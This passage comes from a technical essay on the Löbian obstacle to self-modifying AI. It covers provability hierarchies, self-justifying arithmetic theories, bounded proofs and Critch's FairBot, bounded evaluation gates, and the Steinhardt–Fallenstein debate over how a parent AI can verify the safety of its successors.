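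Joosten also proves that the levels of provability match levels of computation. If T is sound, the sets that a program with a halting oracle can list are exactly those that sentences about level-1 provability can define. Level 2 corresponds in the same way to an oracle that decides whether programs using the halting oracle halt, and so on. Adding an oracle therefore does not cleanly separate the two limits, since a parent with an oracle avoids both for weaker successors but still faces both for equally powerful ones. An exact copy of the parent again isolates the Löbian obstacle at this level, because the parent can recognize the copy by its text but cannot approve it by proof.

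### Theories that prove their own consistency

The computer scientist Dan Willard spent decades studying theories of arithmetic that are weak enough to escape Gödel's second theorem. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, calls a theory *self-justifying* if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The first condition is easy to meet by adding an axiom that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. But the new axiom makes a theory like PA inconsistent, so Willard looks for theories that remain consistent when it is added.

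These theories restrict how fast numbers can grow. Starting from 2, a hundred doublings give a number with about a hundred binary digits, while a hundred squarings give one with more than 10³⁰. Gödel's argument uses large numbers to code proofs about proofs, and a theory that cannot prove that every number has a square may be unable to prove that those numbers exist. *Self-verifying axiom systems, the incompleteness theorem and related reflection principles* (Willard, 2001) shows that some theories that do not assume every number has a square can prove their own consistency for restricted kinds of proof. If they also do not assume that any two numbers have a sum, some can prove it for ordinary proofs.

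The restricted proofs limit the use of *modus ponens*, the rule that derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Without this rule, a proof of ψ may have to be enormously longer, and the theory cannot prove that a number large enough to code it exists. The distribution condition can then fail, and the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works. Some of Willard's theories allow modus ponens when φ is simple enough.

These theories are still undecidable. Willard's main theories prove every true statement that a finite calculation can confirm, including every true statement that a program halts. If their axioms are true, they never prove that a program halts when it doesn't. A procedure for deciding which statements are theorems would therefore solve the halting problem. Willard also points out that no procedure can tell which sentences of the form "every number passes this check" in their language are true.

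Pakhomov gives a more natural example, a weak theory of sets that proves that each particular whole number exists but not that every number has a successor. Any proof in this theory uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of the axioms is true in some finite structure, so no proof can reach a contradiction. Pakhomov shows that the theory can prove its own consistency, even for proofs with unrestricted modus ponens. The theory can also imitate Robinson's arithmetic R, a very weak theory of whole numbers. Any consistent theory that can do this is undecidable, so Pakhomov's theory is too.

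These theories prove consistency, which is weaker than soundness. According to Willard, the theories in the 2001 paper cannot prove the full soundness schema (the reflection principle), but they can prove an approximation to it. The later paper gives the details for a restricted kind of proof. Some theories can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" whenever φ is a statement that a finite calculation can settle, or a statement that some number passes a check. They cannot prove it for all statements that *every* number passes a check.

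For those statements, Willard offers a weaker version. If the theory proves that every number has a property, it also proves that, for each x, all numbers below the square root of x have it. Someone who knows that every number has a square can recover the full version by choosing, for any number u, an x greater than u². The theory cannot prove that such an x always exists, so this argument cannot be carried out within it.

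In the register example, the limited reflection should be enough. A finite calculation determines whether a pair is safe. If the registers can hold only finitely many pairs, the parent can prove the third line of its argument for each pair and combine the results. It could then approve a successor that uses the parent's own theory, provided the successor accepts only proofs of the restricted kind. This would remove the Löbian obstacle but not undecidability. But if the specification covered every request a successor could ever receive, the parent would need reflection for statements about all numbers and would face the Löbian obstacle again.

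Willard thinks the sacrifice may be acceptable in engineering, because computers mostly use multiplication that rounds its results, and some of these theories can prove that rounded multiplication always gives an answer. This is reasonable for calculation, but a parent also needs to reason about what its successors will do, and it is unclear how much of that reasoning such a weak theory could support.

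### Accuracy, trust and human reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), from the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), combines self-reference with trust in a way that shows what each contributes. It considers a system that answers questions and may reply "don't know". The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem is that a system that is accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning.

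In Panigrahy and Sharan's main example, the system A has to judge whether a program halts on every input. They construct a program G that takes two inputs, another program P and a text that may be a record of A's work on P. If the text is a genuine record in which A concludes that P always halts, G runs P on the same two inputs and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise G stops at once.

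Suppose A concludes that G always halts, and G receives its own code and the record of this conclusion as input. If A is accurate, G halts on this input and outputs something different from its own output, which is impossible. So an accurate A never concludes that G always halts. Yet if A is accurate, G does always halt, because it runs P only when A has concluded that P always halts. Anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always halts.

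Panigrahy and Sharan state their lemma, that A can never approve G, without assuming that A is accurate, but the lemma needs that assumption. A system that approves every program also approves G. Given the record of that approval, G calls itself endlessly and never produces an output, so the approval is wrong but leads to no contradiction. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

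Self-reference, which also makes halting undecidable, prevents an accurate system from answering. People who trust the system can answer because they take its accuracy as a premise. In the other theorems, self-reference also stops the system and trust lets people answer, though not all of the problems involved are undecidable.

| Problem for the system | Is it undecidable? | What people must assume for their short proof |
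|---|---|---|
| Does a program halt on every input? | Yes | The system is accurate |
| Does a program run forever on a given input? Is a planning problem impossible to solve? | Yes | The system is accurate |
| Does a program keep running past N steps? Is there no route between two points of a finite network? | No | The system is accurate |
| Does a program have some other non-trivial extensional property? | Yes | The system is accurate, always halts, and does not itself produce the property when a program runs it |
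| Does a program halt with high probability? | Yes | The system always halts and its stated probabilities are roughly right |

The third row best separates the two ingredients. Running a program for N steps shows whether it halts within N steps, so undecidability plays no part. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that asks A whether this very program will halt within N steps. It halts if A answers no, and otherwise loops forever. If A answered no with a few steps to spare, the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A that has to finish by then must therefore reply "don't know". People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program will not halt in time, however large N is. Their trust saves them a long computation, but it does not let them solve anything that a computer could not.

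The last row replaces accuracy with *calibration*. If the system has any chance of answering "halts", that chance must be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting. The program in the proof runs the system many times to estimate how often it answers "halts", then loops if the answer comes more than half the time and halts if it comes less often. Any positive probability of answering "halts" then violates calibration, so the system never gives this answer, and the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always reply "don't know", which is slightly too strong. Their definition also lets it answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, since that is within 0.25 of the program's real chance of not halting, but the system still never gives the right answer.

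People can prove that G always halts only by assuming that A is accurate, and the proof fails if A is not. A second machine with the same assumption could give the same proof, so none of this shows that human minds can do something no machine can. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew that conclusion from Gödel's theorems, and Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their own result from it. The ZFC parent also relies on a premise about PA when it reasons about the PA successor, but it can prove that premise.

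A also cannot solve the problem by adopting people's assumption that A is accurate. If its designers add that premise, they have built a new system, A′, which can solve the problem about G. But a new program, G′, then poses the same problem for A′ that G posed for A. Panigrahy and Sharan observe that such additions only move the problem one step further. People who want to solve the problem about G′ in the same way have to trust A′ as well.

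## Whether checking the successor's code in detail avoids the problem

The parent needs the soundness schema only because it reasons from the successor's proofs. It could instead work out what the successor does by analyzing its code, as engineers do when they verify software. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student with experience in verification, made this objection in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a late 2013 LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Benja Fallenstein, later a co-author of the paper on the suggester-verifier agent, defended the research.

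Steinhardt gave two reasons for thinking that the Löbian obstacle matters little: people predict their own future behaviour without any trouble from Löb's theorem, and programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable. The second reason concerns Rice's theorem, and much of the exchange is about whether it also applies to Löb's.

### Choosing a program that is easy to analyse

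Steinhardt describes a program X that stores the state of the world and a number called utility, and picks its actions with a function named chooseAction. The parent can replace this function with another, chooseAction2, which would turn X into X2. Before doing so, it looks for a proof that from some step onwards, X2 will always have higher utility than X.

No procedure can settle this for every possible chooseAction2. Steinhardt suspected this, and Fallenstein sketched the proof, which again uses a function that does the opposite of the procedure's verdict on it. Neither thought the result decisive, because the parent can choose a chooseAction2 that is easy to analyse.

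Steinhardt's method divides the possible states into finitely many pieces. The parent draws an arrow from one piece to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. Every real run of the program follows the arrows, although some paths may not match any real run. The result is a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states, and a computer can check all its paths.

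For example, let the state be a robot's battery charge, which can be any number from 0 to 100, and let utility equal the charge. At each step the robot either charges, which adds 10 to 20 points, up to the maximum, or works, which uses at most 5 points. The old function charges only when the battery is below 40, and the new one charges whenever it is below 80. The charge starts at 50.

| Charge now | What the new program does | Charge at the next step |
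|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | Charges | 60 to 80 |
| 60 to 70 | Charges | 70 to 90 |
| 70 to 80 | Charges | 80 to 100 |
| 80 to 90 | Works | 75 to 90 |
| 90 to 100 | Works | 85 to 100 |

Under the new program, the charge is at least 70 after two steps, and the last three rows show that it never falls below 70 after that. Under the old program, the charge never reaches 60, because the program charges only from below 40 and gains at most 20. The new program is therefore better from the second step onwards, and the five rows cover infinitely many possible charges.

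A cruder division can make the check inconclusive even when the program is fine. If all charges below 70 form a single piece, that piece has an arrow to itself, since a charge of 45 may rise only to 55. The automaton then has a path that stays below 70 forever. The parent can try smaller pieces or a different program. Another commenter, who knew the field of program semantics, objected to Steinhardt's remark that undecidability hardly arises in practice, saying that it arises constantly and that researchers deal with it by restricting the programs they analyse. Steinhardt described the tools in much the same way, as programs that may return "unsure", so the two differed mainly in emphasis.

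Nothing in the battery proof goes from "φ is provable" to φ. Löb's theorem is therefore no obstacle to it.

### When the new function acts on proofs

The method fails when chooseAction2 is the proof-checking successor from the register example. The parent has to draw an arrow for every pair the successor might write, and one arrow leads to the penalty unless the parent can rule out that some text proves "5 and 5 is safe". Ruling this out requires proving that T is consistent, and dividing the analysis into smaller pieces does not make that easier. The analysis succeeds only if every action available to the successor is acceptable anyway, which is how the filter described earlier makes a program safe.

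A third commenter made a related point from experience writing a verifier for programs on Microsoft's .NET platform. Instructions in these programs take values from a stack and fail if a value has the wrong type, so the verifier works out which types could be on the stack after each instruction. A human had devised this form of proof, and the software only filled in the details for each program. The commenter argued that an AI limited to forms of proof that humans had prepared would have large gaps in its abilities, while one that devised its own would need some reason to trust them.

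Steinhardt also noted that a program analyser can run on its own code without anything special happening. This is true of most properties one would check, such as never reading memory the program has not reserved. But if the analyser's proofs can use everything in T, establishing that all its own verdicts are true amounts to establishing the soundness schema again.

Steinhardt then suggested requiring a proof of safety with each proposed chooseAction2. This would exclude some safe functions that have no such proof, but that did not seem very restrictive to Steinhardt. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this requirement, and that research on the Löbian obstacle "has nothing to do with trying to work around undecidability". A program that requires such proofs seems unable to approve the successors one wants, because they also act on proofs. Fallenstein had briefly hoped, at a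 workshop that April, that undecidability might be overcome too, until Paul Christiano showed that the hope was unfounded.

Steinhardt agreed that a parent cannot approve a successor merely by arguing that it will do only what it proves safe. He called this strategy naive and said that the proof system has to contribute more than this argument. Fallenstein answered that Steinhardt's own proposal depends on the same inference, because we expect an AI with a proof requirement to be safe only because changes with a proof of safety are safe. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason this way, but it is hard to see what else would recommend the proposal. People can easily make the inference from outside T, so Löb's theorem matters only if the parent has to make it too.

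### The millionth successor

Fallenstein thinks that the parent has to make it because there could be a long series of agents. The first AI builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The 999,999th is much more intelligent than the first and designs the millionth on principles that the first AI's human designers do not understand. The designers therefore cannot approve the first AI by analysing the millionth in detail. They need a general argument that the millionth is safe because its builder builds only safe AIs, as did the builder before it.

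Let G(n) be the sentence "AI number n does nothing unsafe and builds only safe successors". AI number n builds AI number n + 1 only when it has a proof of G(n + 1) in the theory T. To carry the argument from one AI to the next, the designers must infer G(n + 1) from □G(n + 1), the sentence that says G(n + 1) is provable in T. They can do this if they believe that T is sound. Like the designers, the first AI cannot understand the later designs, so it has to use the same argument when it approves the second AI. But it reasons in T, which does not supply the step from □G(n + 1) to G(n + 1).

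Reading the second AI's code more closely does not avoid the problem, because that code contains no design for the third AI. The second AI will work out that design later, partly from what it learns about the world. To inspect the design beforehand, the first AI would have to do the second's research itself and correctly guess what the second will observe. Fallenstein observed that today's verification tools reason about things like a counter that falls with each pass through a loop and must eventually reach zero. Reasoning about a program that will write another program, which will write yet another, seems to require the claim that the first program will reason correctly.

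A long series is possible without this claim, in a way that fits Steinhardt's position well. Suppose that every generation replaces only its chooseAction function, accepts a new one only if it passes the piece-and-arrow check, and leaves the check unchanged. The parent can prove in T that any function that passes is safe, because this is a theorem about one particular algorithm. It follows by induction that every later generation is safe. Amin's tower of interpreters has a guarantee of this kind. Löb's theorem does not block the proof because the check relies on far less than all of T, so the parent is in the same position as the ZFC parent with a PA successor.

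The series cannot use any function that the check cannot analyse, and it cannot adopt a better check unless the parent provided for one. Steinhardt expected the objection that this would severely hamper an AI, and answered that such techniques have been extraordinarily successful with fairly complex systems. Fallenstein wanted assurance about distant descendants without unduly restricting how they work. They thus disagreed about how much of its ability an AI would keep under the restriction, and neither had a way to measure that.

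### Approving a design without predicting its actions

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that an author cannot say exactly what a character much more intelligent than the author would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply this to self-modifying agents as *Vinge's principle*, that a parent should be able to approve a more intelligent successor without knowing in advance which actions the successor will take. For example, the engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they could have beaten the world champion themselves, but they had good reason to expect the moves to be strong.

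In the register example, a parent that predicts the successor's choice proves that the successor will write 2 and 6, then checks by arithmetic that this pair is safe. A parent that follows Vinge's principle leaves the choice of pair to the successor, so the parent needs the third line of its argument to hold for every pair.

Reasoning about a successor without predicting its actions is called *Vingean reflection*. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list it as one of four research topics for designing highly reliable agents, along with realistic world-models, decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

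A parent that can predict everything its successor will do avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it must do the hard thinking it wanted the successor to do. This objection is practical rather than a theorem, and it is weaker for the many useful successors that are no more intelligent than their parents. A parent might build a thermostat, or a second machine to work in a place it cannot reach, and predict either completely. It might also have enough spare time to simulate a successor that will later have to act fast. Vinge's principle applies fully only when the successor will find actions that the parent could not have found.

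The parent can also predict just part of the successor's behavior. With the filter described earlier, it predicts only that no bad write will get through. This works only when a machine can detect the harm beforehand.

Even if a parent understands a successor's design, analyzing it in detail may be impractical. In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) objected that formal verification scales badly, because the computations become intractable and people must spend long hours writing correct specifications. Fallenstein expected future AIs to prove theorems about all their own components. Humans find this laborious partly because their intuitions about why a program works are not in the form of a formal proof, but designers could build an AI whose intuitions translate easily into one.

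Some of those theorems would be modest. For an image-recognition algorithm, the AI might prove only that it finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works under assumptions that experience supports. The AI could recover from errors in such an algorithm. Fallenstein did not think the AI should accept the same standard for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep its goals. If verification took less computation, parent programs could check and approve more designs in detail, but they would still lack a proof about a design that does not exist yet.

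### Checking that the successor keeps the rule

The parent can't conclude that whatever its successor does will be good just by checking that the successor has the same proof-checking rule and the same goal. Fallenstein describes this shortcut in Muehlhauser's interview. The check establishes the first two lines of the parent's argument but not the third.

The designers could have the parent approve any successor that keeps the rule, though they would have to justify this from outside T, as with the rule for exact copies. The parent could then make real improvements, such as replacing the part that searches for proofs with something much faster, even something nobody understands, because the unchanged checker would still examine every result.

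Another commenter in the thread proposed a test case. An AI controls a robotic arm in a box that contains ingredients for a cake and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI can also edit its own code, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the module would veto replacing bubble sort with merge sort, a faster way to sort a list.

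Suppose the module works by proof. Both methods always produce the same list, so if nothing else depends on speed, the AI can prove that the edited program will act exactly as the current one would. If the gate only requires the edit to be no worse than leaving the code alone, this proof is enough, and the AI doesn't need to trust its own theory. But if the gate requires a proof that the edited program will never press the button, proving that the two programs act the same is not enough, because the AI may be unable to prove that its current program never will either.

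So a comparative standard allows changes that preserve behaviour, but it helps less with changes that make the AI more capable. If the planner has a minute to find a recipe, faster sorting lets it consider more recipes and perhaps choose a different one. If it does, the two programs act differently, and the AI again needs a reason to infer from the module's approval that the new plan is safe.

### Approving exact copies by a special rule

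Wei Dai, a participant in the earlier LessWrong discussions of the problem, proposed a solution based on *quining*, a technique that lets a program refer to its own source code. Its central idea is a special rule for self-modification that lets the agent become a program it recognizes as having its own design, without proving that the program's future proofs are true.

Yudkowsky objected that the proposal has one standard for self-modification and another for every other action. It therefore conflicts with what he calls the *naturalistic principle*, that an agent should judge its future self by the consequences, as it judges any other part of the world. He did not object that the proposal violates Vinge's principle, since the agent doesn't predict what the copy will do.

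In the register example, suppose the parent could install a copy of itself on a second computer, where the goal is a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The copy would still look for proofs about the original goal, so it would write 2 and 6 and incur the penalty. Under a rule that only compares texts, the parent would approve the copy anyway. The rule also can't help the parent evaluate a small assistant that has quite different code but would do the job perfectly. It is also unclear what counts as self-modification when an agent can rent a computer, leave instructions for someone else or train another system.

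Designers could repair the first fault by adding a condition about where the copy runs, and could repair other faults in the same way. The objection therefore shows only that the rule is narrow. One commenter on the paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accepted the naturalistic principle as a step forward but wanted a toy problem that forces an agent to respect it. The commenter found it mysterious that such problems are so hard to devise. A special rule may be adequate for a designer who wants one agent to keep running the same program.

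### Confidence without proofs

The parent could also test the successor instead of relying on proof. A commenter on Steinhardt's side suggested running the offspring in simulation and looking for situations where it behaves differently from its parent, which doesn't involve Löb's theorem. Fallenstein answered, in the interview, that the important question is how an early rewrite will turn out after the AI has become far more intelligent and spread through the solar system, and that nobody can simulate that without already having the resources of such an AI. This is a good objection for rewrites with such distant effects, but it gives no reason to avoid simulating a successor that will work in a warehouse for a week.

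Steinhardt's preferred tool was the *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. In a related technique, the parent gives the system a danger score that is never negative and shows that the score is not expected to rise at any step. If the score starts at 0.01 and disaster means a score of 1, the chance of disaster is at most 1 per cent, however many steps there are. The method weakens Yudkowsky's argument about a hundred risky rewrites, which assumes that the risks are independent. If one hidden flaw accounts for the risk at every step, a hundred rewrites may be hardly more dangerous than one.

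Fallenstein accepted that martingales allow somewhat larger risks at some steps. Keeping the risk of each rewrite below one in 100 billion is enough for a 99 per cent chance of getting through a billion rewrites, but it is not necessary. Fallenstein still thought that most steps would need extreme confidence, and that formal proof is the only known way to get it for situations unlike any that people can test. To use Steinhardt's method, the parent must also show that installing a successor does not raise the expected danger. If the successor makes its own judgements, the parent must still assess how good they are, though the method makes it less obvious that this assessment has to be a proof.

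### The missing example, and human reasoning

Steinhardt still worried that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract. Steinhardt thought researchers should give concrete examples of systems that run into the obstacle, and the examples Steinhardt knew from AI and verification suggested that systems do not run into it. Fallenstein could offer toy models, such as an AI that has a complete logical description of its environment and still cannot approve the successors it should. Fallenstein could not describe a real-world, self-rewriting general AI that meets the obstacle, but only because nobody could then describe any such AI.

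This reply explains why the example was missing but does not supply one. The toy models show that the obstacle is real for agents that act on proofs in a fixed theory. The further claim that a capable AI would have to be such an agent, at least in the part that approves rewrites, rests on Fallenstein's view about the confidence required. MIRI's researchers did not claim much more than this. They were trying to find a precise problem that existing accounts of reasoning could not solve. In the thread, Muehlhauser quoted Christiano as saying that nobody expects the world to end because an AI could not handle the Löbian obstacle.

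Steinhardt's other doubt concerned human reasoning. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning is not subject to Löb's theorem, but denied that it is reliable enough, and proposed a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would end up with very different values, stop working, or realize that it could not be confident enough in each change and stop changing itself early. The only known way to continue would be to use formal proofs.

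Steinhardt agreed, with some hedges, that the real disagreement was essentially about a third kind of reasoning, one closer to human thought than to logic, not subject to Löb's theorem, and still safe enough for self-modification. Such a method seemed likely to him because human reasoning exists. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI research would find it by accident.

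Christiano took a position between the two. People somehow reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, and no formal framework at the time captured this. He saw people's ability to reason this way as a reason to look for a framework, since it suggests that one exists. He also thought it unfair to dismiss the issue by pointing to successful program analysis, because simple Gödel-style arguments show that the desired claims about a program that searches for proofs cannot be proved, and most interesting reasoners are harder to analyse than such a program. He added that proving things about these reasoners was never an end in itself, and that justified beliefs about them would be enough, including beliefs based on experience.

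## Which remedies answer which limit

Christiano suggested relaxing the requirement on the parent program so that it can accept justified beliefs instead of proofs. The parent can also evaluate candidates only by what they do within a fixed time, or still require proof but use different axioms. These changes help with different limits, and each has a drawback.

### Judging a candidate within a fixed time

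In the model of Moser and colleagues, a program scores 1 if it ever outputs 1 on input 0. Their bounded score requires it to do so within N steps. Theorem 3 describes a searcher that looks for an improvement in the bounded score among the first B proposals from some source. The source has a fixed number of steps to produce each proposal, because it might otherwise run forever without producing one. The searcher runs the parent and each proposal that arrives in time for N steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the parent, or reports that it found none. This procedure always halts, and for the bounded score it is reliable and exhaustive over the proposals that arrive in time. The limits can vary from case to case, provided the searcher can calculate them beforehand.

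Bounded evaluation replaces the original question with one that a machine can answer, so the candidate that does the opposite of the verdict no longer causes a contradiction. Suppose q runs the gate on itself. The gate simulates q until q halts or N steps have passed. If q halted after 900 steps, those steps would have to include a simulation of all 900 as well as q's response to the verdict, which is impossible. So q does not finish in time, its bounded score is 0, and the gate rejects it. After the deadline, q's run of the gate returns the verdict, and q outputs 1. By the original score, q is a good program that the gate rejected, so Theorem 1 still holds for that score.

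Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of turns, a time limit on each turn, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. With ten possible observations and 20 turns, there may be 10²⁰ histories, so the calculation is hardly practical. If the rewards are real numbers that a program can only approximate, no procedure can always tell which of two agents does better. The gate can still accept a candidate whose lead exceeds a known margin.

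### A rising score and a falling one

With a single task, a gate that uses the bounded score never lowers the true score, because a candidate that outputs 1 within N steps really does output 1. With several tasks it can, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each replacement raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. In the ten-task version, program i solves the first i tasks immediately, fails the last i, and waits N + 1 steps before correctly answering those in between.

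| Program | Solved in time | Solved late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate approves all five replacements, and its verdict on the bounded score is correct each time. No one is trying to deceive the gate, and no program refers to itself. Each replacement produces one slow answer faster but no longer produces another.

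Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation periodically with a longer deadline. In this example, a deadline somewhat longer than N + 1 steps would show that the score had fallen from 10 to 5. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule. A longer deadline has the same weakness as a short one, since other programs may wait even longer.

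If the parent can switch off its successor after N steps, this solves the problem, because the successor does nothing that the gate has not simulated. A program that waits N steps before writing 5 and 5 still passes the test, but it is switched off before it can write. However, no successor can then run for longer than the gate can simulate, which rules out most useful successors.

### Proofs of limited length

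A similar restriction seems to remove the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the successor accepts only proofs of at most k symbols, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has such a proof in T. For any particular k and φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ. If φ has a proof that short, T proves φ and therefore the implication. If it has none, T proves this through a finite check of every text of up to k symbols, and the implication follows because its first half is false. Only finitely many pairs can have a safety proof of at most k symbols, so the parent can combine these results and approve a successor that uses the parent's own axioms.

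The difficulty is the length of the parent's proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000 symbols, a proof that checks every text would have to cover about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of them. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that there are much shorter proofs, whose length grows at most as a fixed power of the limit k. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, cite a result of Pudlák and Harvey Friedman that a proof in T that T has no contradiction of up to k symbols must have at least kᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. To their knowledge, it is an open question whether about k symbols are enough.

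If the parent also has a length limit, and approving a successor with limit k takes more than k symbols, the parent's limit must be higher than its successor's, and the limits shrink with each generation. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof can exceed the limit in this way. They describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will take action D. It takes action C if it finds one and D if it does not. If T is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program take C, and the proved sentence would be false. The program therefore takes D. T can prove this by a finite check that the search fails, but that proof is longer than k symbols, and so longer than any proof the search considered.

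One general proof covering every k would make the proof for each k short, since inserting a particular number adds only about as many symbols as the number has digits. But Löb's theorem applies again. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that if T proves that, for every k, □ₖp(k) implies p(k), then T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. (The theorem also allows other length limits that grow fast enough with k.) Suppose p(k) is "5 and 5 is safe" for every k. The premise is then that this sentence is true if it has a proof of any length, which is the familiar instance of the soundness schema. So the parent can prove the bounded instances for 5 and 5 one at a time, but if T is consistent, it cannot prove them all with one general proof.

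Duclaux and colleagues restate the theorem for a specific version of PA and checked it in Lean. In their version, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols whenever k is large enough. A length limit would therefore not protect a successor whose theory included the general premise, because the proof that 5 and 5 is safe would fit within the limit. Earlier versions assumed that T can confirm a proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the second proof's length grows as a fixed power of the first's, and prove that their system meets this condition.

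The same theorem can also help programs rely on each other. Critch describes FairBot, a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for the other, and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all got it wrong at first. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The premise of Critch's theorem therefore follows from FairBot's code, without any assumption that T is sound. The claim that 5 and 5 is safe is different, because proving it does not make it true.

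### Stronger axioms for the parent

Another remedy is to give the parent stronger axioms than its successor, as with the ZFC parent and the PA successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories in which T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ adds the schema for T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₇ has axioms stating that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can then approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in ZFC and cannot approve another ZFC successor by this argument. The theories are all consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

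Designers could instead start with a million levels, since a machine could recognize the axioms just as well. But Fallenstein and Soares count continuing unchanged as a rewrite too, so an agent that needed a new approval every second would use up a million levels in less than twelve days.

For some goals, a sequence of theories can go on forever. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes such a sequence, which Fallenstein worked out with Christiano. Every theory in it is sound, and an agent that uses one can approve a successor that uses the next.

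One simple sequence of this kind counts down from m, the code number of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC, if there is one. Call PA consistent to depth 1 if it is consistent, to depth 2 if it remains consistent after adding the axiom that it is consistent to depth 1, and so on. Let theory n be PA plus the axiom that if m exists, PA is consistent to depth m − n. Each theory can prove that the next is consistent by considering two cases. If m exists, the theory assumes one more level of consistency than the next, which is enough for the proof. If m does not exist, ZFC is consistent, and PA can prove that this makes the next theory consistent too. If ZFC is in fact consistent, as mathematicians believe, all the extra axioms are true because their condition is never met, and the countdown never ends.

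As with the penalty specification, consistency is enough for any goal of the form "at no time does harm occur". Fallenstein and Soares show that some numerical goals also fit this form. Suppose an agent adds up its utility over all future steps and gives later steps less weight, so that the total is finite. To show that an action is at least as good as the default, the agent has to prove that, wherever it stops the two sums, the action's utility so far plus the most it could still add is at least the default's utility so far. Each of these comparisons is a finite calculation if the utilities and weights are computable fractions and the program can compute the sum of all the weights. The goal of earning the 20 dollars at some unspecified time does not fit this form.

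There is a limit to what such sequences can provide, because no program can list an endless sequence of sound theories that each prove the full soundness schema for the next, including statements about all numbers. A theory that proved this schema could also prove the next theory *2-consistent*, meaning that the next theory remains consistent after adding every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check". But no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from this known result in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* and investigate whether sequences that are harder to compute can do better.

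Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a sequence of theories in which each proves the full schema for the next. Fallenstein points out that these theories are consistent but unsound, so an agent that used them could approve a successor because of a false theorem.

None of these sequences provides an exhaustive gate. A machine can check proofs in every theory they contain, so each sound theory leaves infinitely many good programs without a proof that they are good. One example is the program r from the section on proof requirements, which writes 5 and 5 only if it finds a proof in a given theory that it is good. A parent that reasons in T₇ can approve the version of r that searches T₆, because T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent. It has to reject the version that searches T₇, which is equally harmless.

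### Assertible instead of true

Weaver adds the predicate *assertible* to the language. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. If φ holds, then φ is assertible. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are assertible, so is ψ. If every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. But there is no axiom for the converse of the first rule, that φ holds if it is assertible, because such an axiom would imply that every justification is correct, including those that use the axiom itself.

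Such an axiom would lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so L does not hold. The missing axiom would then imply that L is not assertible, which is L itself, so L would hold after all. Weaver also drops the assumption that sentences using the new predicate are either true or false, because it would cause trouble too.

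Weaver's system has an axiom stating that its other axioms are assertible. By going through an arbitrary proof line by line, the system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system still cannot conclude in general that its theorems are true.

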